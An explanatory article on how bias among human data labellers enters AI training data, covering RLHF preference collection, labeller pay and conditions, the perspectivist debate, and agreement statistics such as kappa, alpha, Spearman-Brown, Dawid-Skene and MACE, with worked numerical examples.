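# Measuring and correcting bias in the people who label AI training data

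## Who labels AI training data, and what happens to the labels?

Data labelling means attaching human judgements, called labels, to the material from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns. For example, a labeller might mark a social-media post as hateful or not, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Developers use large collections of labels to train and test models, and for both purposes they treat the labels as ground truth, meaning the correct answers. Companies and researchers also call labellers annotators, raters or data workers.

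Labeller bias is consistent error that comes from the labeller rather than from the thing being judged. For example, one labeller might give almost everything a high mark, while another marks down any answer in an informal style, whatever its content. Psychologists have studied this bias in examiners and interviewers since the early twentieth century, and survey researchers have found similar biases in questionnaire answers. In AI, it can affect many more people because a model can learn the bias and repeat it to millions of users. It is difficult to measure because labels also differ when people legitimately disagree about what is helpful or hateful.

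### From one response to a trained model

OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read users' real ChatGPT conversations in a programme called Project Lily. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes their routine from leaked documents. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT responses. The instruction guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The faults to look for include flattery, condescension, emojis and stock AI phrasing, according to Tech Times UK's summary of the same reporting, *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

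Labels can be categories, ratings on a scale or choices between responses. OpenAI used all three in its 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and published the procedure in unusual detail. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews it alongside the public documents of four other developers. An InstructGPT labeller saw four to nine responses to the same prompt. For each response, the labeller answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it followed the instruction or denigrated a protected group, and rated its overall quality from 1 to 7. The labeller then ranked the responses from best to worst, with ties allowed. OpenAI split every ranking into pairwise choices, each recording which of two responses the labeller preferred. Four responses yield six pairs and nine yield thirty-six, minus any ties.

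Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, asked for pairwise choices directly. Its labellers chatted with a model that offered two replies at a time, and chose one to continue with. They also indicated how strongly they preferred it, but Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Work on Google's Gemini looks similar. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, reproduces a contract worker's account of reading a prompt and two responses, choosing the one closer to the guidelines and rating it for any violations of them.

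When several people label the same item, the developer usually combines their labels into one, using the majority vote for categories and choices or the mean for ratings. If three of five labellers call a post hateful, the dataset lists it as hateful and omits the two dissenting labels. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, then learns to predict the recorded label from the text.

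Chatbots learn from labels less directly. Developers use labellers' pairwise choices, known as preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that gives a single score to any prompt and response. Training raises the scores of responses that labellers preferred and lowers the scores of those they rejected. The chatbot then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the chatbot produce high-scoring responses more often. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Even if each comparison comes from a single labeller and no explicit vote takes place, the reward model averages across people because it is fitted to all their choices at once.

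Labellers never see most of the responses their labels influence. The preference data that Anthropic released from its 2022 work contain about 160,000 comparisons, but a reward model trained on such data can score as many responses as the developer generates. Developers also set some labels aside and check how often a finished model agrees with them.

Chalkidis notes that developers increasingly have models generate feedback from written principles instead of collecting it from people. But people still supply standards for judging work. A program can check whether code runs, but no comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them".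 A professional's bias can enter through those criteria as easily as through a rating.

### The people who do the work

Nobody has a reliable count of labellers. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, estimates that there are millions of data workers, a disproportionate share of them in the Global South. Developers reach most of them through outside vendors. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The respondents worked for 28 of these vendors, including Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI. Some individual OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

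Recruitment can be abrupt. 凤凰网 describes how a former content writer, given the pseudonym Katya, went from a LinkedIn advertisement to a video interview with an AI called Melvin. Mercor, a vendor that specialises in professionals, then offered her work if she accepted a background check and monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were writing sample prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Managers referred only to "the client" and never explained the purpose of the project, which stopped two days after she began. For her next assignment, the induction call came 45 minutes after the contract, and she graded real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions.

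Pay varies widely. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025. The most common income was $200 to $300 a month, against a national average of $540, and about half the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Fifty-one respondents had worked directly for OpenAI. A Venezuelan labeller in Colombia earned 5 to 25 US cents a task, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). In the American survey, the median was $15 an hour. Project Lily reportedly pays more than $50 an hour, and recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, the same rate reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

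Expertise explains only part of that range. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows that in early December 2026, one platform advertised $300 an hour and another $24 for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. Advertised rates also leave out unpaid time. Two-thirds of the American respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid when no tasks were available.

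Instructions and time limits probably affect the labels more than pay does. One Project Lily reviewer complained that the rules constantly shift and often clash. Among the American respondents, 36% called their training ineffective, and 46% said that several times a week or more they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Most had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those workers said it was often too short for accurate work. A former worker for Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. A trainer writing in The Spinoff recalled that the hourly rate fell after a set number of minutes, so people kept working for less, prepared without pay or submitted poor work. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised material that they lacked the expertise to judge. AWU-CWA and TechEquity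 report that in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

Both surveys probably overstate the grievances of the workforce as a whole. Wilson and colleagues found their respondents through a data workers' collective, and the American organisers circulated their survey on social media and through worker networks, where people with complaints are more likely to answer. Developers could supply better figures but mostly do not. OpenAI disclosed in 2022 that it had used 40 contractors, with 53% in Southeast Asia, 17% in the United States, and three-quarters under 35. Anthropic's labellers that year all lived in the United States, and 68% were White. Chalkidis found no comparable information from OpenAI for GPT-4 or its successors, and only a general statement from Anthropic that it works with several data work platforms.

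Employers check the work. At OpenAI's vendors, some contractors review the output of others. Part of their job is to watch for colleagues who have secretly used AI, which is grounds for dismissal. A Telus worker described weekly quality-control tasks. Of the American respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 86% found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear.

Academic projects are smaller, and researchers are usually more open about their checks. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted labelling, researchers recruited people on the platform Prolific and paid them $12 an hour. They required English as a first language, some college education and an approval rating of at least 95% on earlier work. They also set test questions based on four quotations on which earlier labellers had agreed very closely.

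Test questions of this kind catch people who are not reading, but they reveal little about how someone labels items on which careful readers differ, where bias can affect the labels most. Screening can also introduce bias. OpenAI chose its 2022 labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers on sensitive content and on rankings. That is a sensible way to find people who understand the instructions, but it also favours people who share the researchers' outlook, including any blind spots.

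### What a label measures, and how it goes wrong

The helpfulness of a response, unlike its word count, is a construct. In psychometrics (the science of psychological measurement), this means a property that a label should capture but that people can only infer from signs. Any set of labels can be assessed for reliability and validity. Reliability is whether an item would get the same label if the same person judged it again next week, or if another labeller judged it. Validity is whether the label measures the construct at all.

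Labels can be reliable and still invalid. Suppose that labellers have five minutes to judge a long technical answer and cannot check its facts, so they all judge it by how fluently it reads. Their ratings may be almost perfectly repeatable, but they measure fluency, and a developer would be wrong to record them as "helpfulness". Project Lily has a milder version of this problem. The guide's definition of an excellent response includes accuracy, but according to Tech Times UK the project does not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes. A high rating is therefore decent evidence about a response's tone and responsiveness but much weaker evidence about its truth.

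A simple equation separates the ways in which a label can miss:

label = true value + systematic error + random error

The true value is the score that an item deserves on the construct. Random error, which has no consistent direction, makes labels less reliable. It occurs when a labeller is tired, misreads a line or wavers between a 4 and a 5. Systematic error shifts labels consistently in one direction, which makes them less valid but can leave their reliability unchanged.

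Imagine five people who rate one chatbot response for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 7. The response deserves a 4, but it has a confident tone, and all five unwittingly add a point for confidence. Each also makes a random slip. (The numbers are invented.)

| Labeller | True value | Shared systematic error | Random error | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +1 | −1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | +1 | +1 | 6 |
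| C | 4 | +1 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 4 | +1 | +1 | 6 |
| E | 4 | +1 | −1 | 4 |
| **Mean** | **4** | **+1** | **0** | **5** |

If labellers' random errors are independent, their effect on the mean rating shrinks with the square root of the number of labellers. When random error typically puts a single rating off by one point, it puts the mean of five off by about 0.45 and the mean of a hundred by 0.1. But if every labeller also rates one point too high, that extra point stays in the mean however many labellers there are. Hiring more people of the same kind therefore makes the mean more precise without removing the error they share.

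Averaging does help with systematic errors that labellers do not share. If one person habitually rates a point too high and another a point too low, their errors cancel out in the mean. One contractor told Cox of either choosing between outputs at random, which adds random error, or deliberately picking the worst one, which adds systematic error. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. The doubt is reasonable as long as the others do not do the same, because averaging dilutes one person's errors.

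Pairwise comparisons remove the bias of a labeller who adds a point to every response, because the extra point cancels out. A bonus for confidence still distorts the ranking, since only confident responses receive it. When labellers compare the response from the table with a more hesitant one that deserves 4.5, the confident response tends to win, 5 to 4.5, although it is worse. A larger panel only makes the majority more certain to choose wrongly, and a reward model trained on such choices will score confidence as if it were helpfulness.

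The true value of 4 in the example is an assumption. Developers do not know the true value for real responses, and a single true value may not exist for constructs such as offensiveness.

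## When is a labeller biased, and when do people simply disagree?

When no true value is available, researchers have to compare a label with something else, such as a written rule, an expert's answer or the average of other labellers. Whether a difference counts as bias depends on how much authority that reference has. It also depends on which of two senses of "bias" one means, and people often confuse them.

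### Two meanings of bias

Bias in statistics means a consistent deviation from a reference, while in everyday and political speech it means the unfair treatment of a group. A labeller who gives every chatbot answer one point too many is biased only in the statistical sense, because it treats no group unfairly.

Labels can also be unfair when the labeller never deviates from the reference. Suppose a company's rule classes every post containing a certain word as abusive, although one ethnic group uses that word as a friendly greeting. A labeller who applies the rule perfectly will produce labels that treat that group unfairly. Something similar happens when the reference is a majority vote and most of the labellers share a prejudice. The prejudiced labellers then match the reference, and the unprejudiced ones appear to be in error. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) makes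 the general point that a single combined label for political judgements favours whichever group is most numerous among the labellers.

In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) analysed ratings of 50,000 social media comments by 10,000 people and found that labellers tended to rate comments about their own racial group as more hateful. They describe this as "sensitivity", meaning that a labeller is more likely than the rest of the pool to choose a particular label. A statistician could call a persistent departure from the average rating a bias, but Sachdeva and colleagues avoid that word because readers may take it in its social sense, and because it implies that there is a correct label, which they believe hate speech does not have.

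How far a labeller deviates from the average depends on who else is in the pool. If Black labellers find a comment more hateful than white labellers do, whichever group is smaller will usually appear to deviate. Recruiting a different pool could reverse the result even if no one changed their mind.

Sachdeva and colleagues welcome sensitivity that helps marginalised people and reject sensitivity that favours positions reinforcing white supremacy. They also admit that the term "sensitivity" could suggest that some labellers are "overly sensitive". Their preference for some sensitivities over others is a moral judgement about what the labels ought to achieve. It doesn't come from the ratings, so anyone who disputes it has to do so on moral grounds. Using a neutral word keeps that judgement separate from the measurement but doesn't remove the need for it.

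### Applying a rule or giving a view

A developer can partly settle whether a disagreement counts as bias by deciding in advance what to ask labellers. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, people apply someone else's rule, whatever they think of it. A social media company needs such labels to train a model that enforces its content policy. In descriptive labelling, people give their own view, which suits a researcher who wants to know how beliefs about hate speech vary.

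The choice between prescriptive and descriptive labelling determines what counts as an error. In prescriptive labelling, a label that conflicts with the rule is wrong even if the labeller sincerely believes it. When two people label the same post differently, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the developer has something to fix. In descriptive labelling, a sincere answer can't be wrong in this way because it only reports what one person thinks. A labeller can still misreport their opinion by misreading the post or clicking the wrong button, and in the data that mistake looks the same as an unusual opinion.

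Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions affect agreement between labellers. They randomly divided 60 labellers into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but with only a short definition of hate speech. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the prescriptive group and 0.15 in the control group. The control group apparently relied on their own views.

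According to Röttger and colleagues, the creators of most language-processing datasets had chosen neither approach, so they neither surveyed opinion properly nor applied one rule consistently. OpenAI's guide for Project Lily may cause the same problem. It reads like a rule, but each contractor has to decide how warm "appropriately warm" is.

The kappa of 0.78 shows that people applied a detailed rule in much the same way, but not that the rule captures hatefulness. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, complain that ever more precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels, because they force people into choices they don't believe in. In their example, official guidelines for marking where people are required labellers to place Monica Lewinsky in the nation's capital, based on a sentence saying that she "came here to get away from the chaos" there. Guidelines also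 never cover everything, so labellers always have to use some personal judgement. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) therefore proposes that labellers record which guideline each label rests on, so that a reviewer could tell whether a rule was misapplied or was itself bad.

### The case for keeping disagreement

Aroyo and Welty's complaint is part of a wider view called perspectivism, which holds that disagreement on subjective labels is information worth keeping. Their evidence came from medical texts, in which labellers identified the relation a sentence expressed between two terms. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one that said that when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. A reader can infer from it that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't quite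 say so. The disagreement shows that the sentence is vague, which a majority vote would have hidden.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers the term "variation" to "disagreement", which suggests that only one view can be right. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) extend the argument to fields that people usually regard as objective. They cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases, so the majority labels did not fully match any one radiologist's diagnoses.

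Cabitza and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong forms of perspectivism. The weak form collects many judgements and then reduces them to one label, for example by a weighted vote. The strong form keeps all the labels while training and testing the model. They argue that this preserves useful information about borderline cases and stops developers from presenting the majority's opinion as fact. They also acknowledge that the strong form requires more labellers and methods that fit poorly with standard machine learning, and that it leaves no single answer key for checking the model. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, go further and call the usual treatment of disagreement as noise a "positivistic fallacy".

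Some of the best evidence for perspectivism comes from preference data. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind two collections of chatbot comparisons, leaving aside cases where people had at most a slight preference. Labellers favoured different responses in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find the causes. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt that could be read in several ways. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response was 356 words long while the other was 53. It would be odd to call either choice a mistake. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the disagreements in one collection and 24% in the other, and a single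 disagreement could have several causes. These causes are the researchers' interpretations, since nobody asked the labellers for their reasons.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) checked whether labellers stood by their reasons, and the results are less favourable to perspectivists. Four labellers read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could give several labels, but had to explain each in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense. On 37.6% of the items, at least one label had lost the support of everyone who had given it. For example, one text put the price of a newspaper insert as low as "5 or 6 cents". A labeller had said this confirmed that an insert could cost as much as $5, but rejected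 that explanation on second reading.

That percentage is probably higher than it would be for ordinary data, because earlier labellers had disagreed on these items. Some people may also have changed their minds because a colleague's argument persuaded them, not because they spotted a slip. But these labellers were mostly master's students in computational linguistics with ample time, and hurried contractors presumably make more slips. Genuine variation also remained. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, and complete agreement would have brought it to 1.

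Perspectivists concede much of this. Cabitza and colleagues accept that some labels differ because of error, inattention or negligence, and Plank calls separating errors from real variation an important open challenge. Aroyo and Welty classify workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and rarely agree with anyone else. This filter would catch people who click at random, but it could also remove the only labeller from a small minority, even though the method is meant to preserve minority views.

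The dispute is therefore mostly about what to assume when nobody knows why labels differ. Researchers who discard every dissenting label as noise lose real opinions, and those who keep them all as perspectives also keep careless mistakes. Sirotkina recommends using one combined label for factual questions and the full range of labels for evaluative ones, such as tone or toxicity. That is a reasonable starting point, although many labelling tasks include both kinds of question.

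### Four hard cases

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) gives a more detailed diagnosis, based on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers. A label can go wrong because the labeller didn't follow the instructions, the instructions were unclear, or the item lacked the necessary information. It can also depend on the labeller's values, or come from the wrong kind of person for the task. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all labels with low agreement as errors and refused to pay large numbers of workers, even though the instructions or the items were more likely at fault.

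If a news report says a company's profits fell and a chatbot's summary says they rose, a labeller who marks the summary as accurate has made an error, because the summary can be checked against the report. Such errors are random if they happen only now and then, but they are labeller bias if they happen mainly when a summary is well written. Errors are harder to identify when labellers judge which of two summaries is better overall. Zhang and colleagues note that people may miss a factual error or give it different weight. A labeller who notices the error but still prefers that summary because it is more complete has made a debatable judgement, which the instructions could have ruled out.

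An insult in an unfamiliar dialect is harder to label, because an outsider may miss a real insult or mistake friendly teasing for abuse. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that labellers who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A sincere reaction like this is a valid answer to "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", but it is poor evidence of what the writer meant. The best available reference is how people who speak the dialect understand the post, though even they may need more context. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, give the example of a slur reclaimed by its targets, where the label depends on who is speaking. If outsiders consistently label harmless posts as abuse, their labels are biased in both senses, because they deviate from that reference and disadvantage the dialect's speakers.

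People can understand a political joke and still disagree about whether it is offensive. Khurana and colleagues distinguish such disagreements from ambiguous cases, which more context could settle. If the developer wants to know how audiences react, a conservative's label and a liberal's label are both correct, and their average mainly reflects how many of each took part. But if the developer has a rule that permits jokes about politicians of any party, a labeller who flags the joke only when it concerns their own party's leader is biased by that standard. The developer can test for this by changing only the party named in the joke and seeing whether the label changes.

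Finally, suppose that someone without medical training rates a chatbot's advice about combining two drugs. They can judge well whether the advice is easy to follow, perhaps better than a doctor can, but they can't check whether it is safe. Doctors are an imperfect reference too. In an earlier version of the perspectivist paper, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) cite a kappa of only 0.25 among experts who graded slides of ovarian cancer.

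Expertise can introduce bias. When Aroyo and Welty asked experts and lay workers what medical sentences expressed, the experts were far more likely to mark relations that were true but not stated in the sentence, because they drew on their own knowledge. The study tested reading, not the quality of advice, so it doesn't show that lay people are fit to judge drug safety.

### What to ask before calling a difference bias

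Calling a labeller biased requires a reference to compare their labels with. This might be a source text, a written rule or the judgement of a defined group, such as speakers of a dialect. The average of the people who did the labelling is a weak substitute, because it can show that one labeller differs from the others but not that the others are right. Where nothing better exists, "difference" or "sensitivity" is a more accurate word than "bias".

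*Does the deviation persist?* One odd label could be a slip, so the pattern has to hold across many items. Giving people the same items again later also helps, since a random slip is unlikely to recur. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing that found only 56 reporting such a check. A labeller who gives the same label each time may still have misunderstood the rule, and asking for reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, can reveal this.

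One sign of bias is that a labeller's judgments depend on something irrelevant to the construct, which is the quality the labels are meant to measure. A labeller who marks down long answers for accuracy is biased, because length is irrelevant to whether an answer is accurate. Marking them down for helpfulness may simply be a preference, since length may well matter to how helpful an answer is. Collecting more labels can't settle what is relevant. The developer has to define the construct first, and people may object to the definition.

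## What can agreement between labellers reveal?

Once a developer has defined the construct, the usual way to check the labels is to have several people label the same items and measure how often they agree. Harvey and colleagues point out that this is practical because anyone can calculate agreement without knowing the correct answers. High agreement is evidence of reliability, but it can't establish validity.

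### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. Suppose that two people judge whether 100 chatbot outputs are safe, with these invented results:

| | B says safe | B says unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says safe** | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| **A says unsafe** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two labellers agree on 92% of the outputs, but two people labelling at random could agree almost as often. If each independently labelled a random 94% of outputs safe, both would say "safe" for 88.36% of them (0.94 × 0.94) and "unsafe" for 0.36% (0.06 × 0.06), so they would agree on 88.72% by chance.

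Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far labellers get beyond that level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. Kappa is negative when labellers agree less often than they would by chance.

Kappa is low here because unsafe outputs are rare. If the labellers had agreed on 46 safe and 46 unsafe outputs and split the other 8 evenly, the number of disagreements would have been the same, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84. When nearly all outputs are safe, chance agreement is already about 89%, so labellers can exceed it by only about 11 percentage points, and eight disagreements remove most of that margin.

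Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but it is a defect only for some purposes. Between them, the two labellers called ten outputs unsafe, but they agreed on only two. That should worry a developer who needs to find the unsafe outputs. It matters less if the developer only wants to estimate what share of outputs are unsafe, since both labellers put it at 6%.

In real data, raw agreement is often high while kappa is low because one label is rare. For *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news passages that might trigger cognitive biases in readers, two annotators checked 50 articles for appeals to what everyone else believes. One found them in three articles and the other in four. They agreed on 45 of the 50, but kappa was only 0.23. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four sets of labels in which fewer than 14% were positive. Raw agreement exceeded 85% in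 all four, while Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, stayed below 0.45. Skewed labels are also common in safety evaluation, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures.

Some researchers instead use Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes as more stable when one category dominates. AC1 assumes less chance agreement as labels become more lopsided, and it comes to 0.91 for the 100 outputs above. A reader who saw only that number would form the opposite impression of the labels from one who saw only 0.29. The table of counts is more informative than either number and takes up little more room.

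Kappa is also imprecise when the sample is small. If labeller B had agreed with A that one more output was unsafe, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42. A 95% confidence interval around the original figure runs from just below 0 to about 0.65. James recommends reporting such intervals and warns against relying on the usual verbal scales, on which 0.29 counts as "fair".

### Ratings and larger groups of labellers

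Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, which makes little sense for ratings. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, a disagreement counts in proportion to the distance between the two ratings. Quadratic weights use the square of that distance, so a 1 against a 7 counts 36 times as much as a 4 against a 5.

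The choice of weights can decide the result. Suppose labeller A uses the ratings from 1 to 6 equally often and labeller B always rates the same response one point higher. They never agree exactly, and ordinary kappa is −0.16. Weighted kappa is 0.53 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic ones. The correlation between their ratings is 1, because correlation ignores a constant difference. Someone who wants to know whether B is biased upwards should therefore compare their average ratings first.

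Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of labellers and allows for items that some of them skipped, which is the normal situation on a labelling platform. It also starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Two category labels either match or don't, but for ratings the researcher chooses a measure of distance, such as the squared difference. Alpha and kappa also calculate chance agreement differently. Cohen's kappa uses each labeller's own rate of choosing each category, whereas alpha uses the rate across all labellers. In the safety example, both labellers call 6% of outputs unsafe, so alpha is also about 0.29. When labellers' rates differ, alpha is lower than kappa.

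In *BAIT*, one annotator found negativity bias in 24 articles and the other found it in 11. Kappa was 0.47, which is possible with those totals only if all 11 articles were among the 24. The annotators apparently had much the same idea of negativity, but one needed more of it before marking an article. A clearer threshold might fix that. If each had marked articles the other hadn't, that would suggest a problem with the definition itself, but kappa could have been similar.

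### How many labellers are enough?

Developers often use the average of several ratings, so the reliability of a single rating can understate the reliability of the labels they use. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers who combine labels should report the reliability of the combined label.

Let r be the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that comes from consistent differences between items. The rest, 1 − r, is random error. Averaging n ratings keeps the consistent part and divides the random part by n. The reliability of the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/n), which simplifies to:

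reliability of the average = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula independently in 1910. If r is a poor 0.3, five labellers have a combined reliability of 0.68, ten have 0.81, and 21 have 0.90. The formula assumes that each added labeller is as reliable as the existing ones and correlates with them just as strongly. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of five AI raters and therefore treats the result as an upper bound.

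A more serious limitation is that r reflects everything labellers have in common, including their shared mistakes. Suppose that 20% of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences in helpfulness, 10% from a tendency of every labeller to rate confident responses higher, and 70% from random error. Suppose also that confidence is unrelated to helpfulness. Then r is 0.3, and the average of ten labellers' ratings again has a reliability of 0.81, but helpfulness accounts for only 54% of the variation in that average. With thousands of labellers, reliability would approach 1, but helpfulness would still account for no more than two-thirds of the variation.

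### Estimating each labeller's errors

A simple average or majority vote counts careful and careless people equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way to estimate how accurate each person is when nobody knows the right answers. They were working on patient records, for which several doctors might take a history from the same patient and write down different things. Applied to labels, their method has four steps:

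1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Estimate how common each category is and how often each labeller gives each label to items in each category.
3. Use those rates to recalculate how probable each true label is for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This is an example of expectation-maximisation (EM), which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". In step 3, the probability that an item belongs to a category is proportional to how common the category is, multiplied by the chance that each labeller would give an item in that category the label they gave this one.

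Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a numerical example in which this calculation overrules a majority. Put in terms of hateful posts, it supposes that 20% of posts are hateful. Two labellers flag a post and a third doesn't:

| | If the post is hateful | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all posts | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that labeller 1 flags it | 0.75 | 0.40 |
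| Chance that labeller 2 flags it | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance that labeller 3 does not | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| **Product** | **0.00975** | **0.0768** |

The probability that the post is hateful is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%. This is low because the first two labellers flag so many harmless posts that their votes are weak evidence, while the third rarely misses a hateful one.

The method can also make use of a biased labeller. If someone flags nearly everything, their flags are weak evidence of harm, but their rare decision not to flag a post is strong evidence that it is harmless. Even a person who always gives the wrong answer is as informative as one who is always right, provided the method has detected the pattern. The method gives no weight to a person whose answers have no connection with the items.

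Passonneau and Carpenter tried the method on 45 English words with several meanings. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose the meaning of each word in about a thousand sentences, with up to 25 people labelling each sentence. Trained students had earlier labelled sentences for the same words, and their alpha was below 0.50 for 20 of them. But for 42 of the 45 words, the method assigned one meaning a probability above 99% in at least four-fifths of the sentences. The workers' labels also cost less than half as much as the students'.

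Those probabilities warrant some caution. Passonneau and Carpenter had no answer key to test them against, and multiplying 25 people's chances together quickly produces extreme numbers. If several people misread a sentence for the same reason, the calculation counts each misreading as independent evidence.

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, simplified the approach in order to deal with workers who click through tasks for money. MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, assumes that labellers are always right when they try and otherwise pick labels out of habit, such as always choosing the first option. For each labeller, it estimates how often they try and which labels they pick when they don't. On a scale with seven categories, this takes seven independent numbers per labeller, compared with 42 for a full set of error rates.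 Having fewer numbers to estimate helps when each person has labelled only a few items.

On three language tasks with expert answers, MACE's trust scores correlated with workers' actual accuracy at 0.90 to 0.91. Each worker's average kappa with the others correlated with accuracy at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13, the last on a task where one label dominated. The final labels improved much less. MACE matched 93%, 94% and 99% of the expert answers, compared with 90%, 93% and 99% for majority vote.

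Hovy and colleagues also warn against using agreement to decide which labellers to remove. Dropping the person who agrees least with the others always raises agreement, even if that person was right. Each further removal raises it again, so there is no natural point to stop before only one labeller is left.

### How the methods perform on AI labelling data

Recent results depend heavily on whether labellers make their mistakes independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the Dawid-Skene method on simulated votes and found that it recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority vote did. But the simulation drew every vote independently, as the method assumes.

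*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used real votes, but from nine language models, not people. The models judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 items from one dataset, Dawid-Skene matched the key 70.7% of the time and plain majority vote 72.0%. On three other datasets, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other. Kohli attributes the poor results to models making the same mistakes on the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

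Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Here c is the average correlation between the labellers' errors, which was 0.39. Nine models were therefore worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. The denominator has the same form as in Spearman and Brown's formula, but they treat correlation between ratings as a sign of quality, whereas correlation between errors makes additional votes less valuable. Without an answer key, a researcher sees only the correlation between ratings and can't tell how much of it comes from shared errors.

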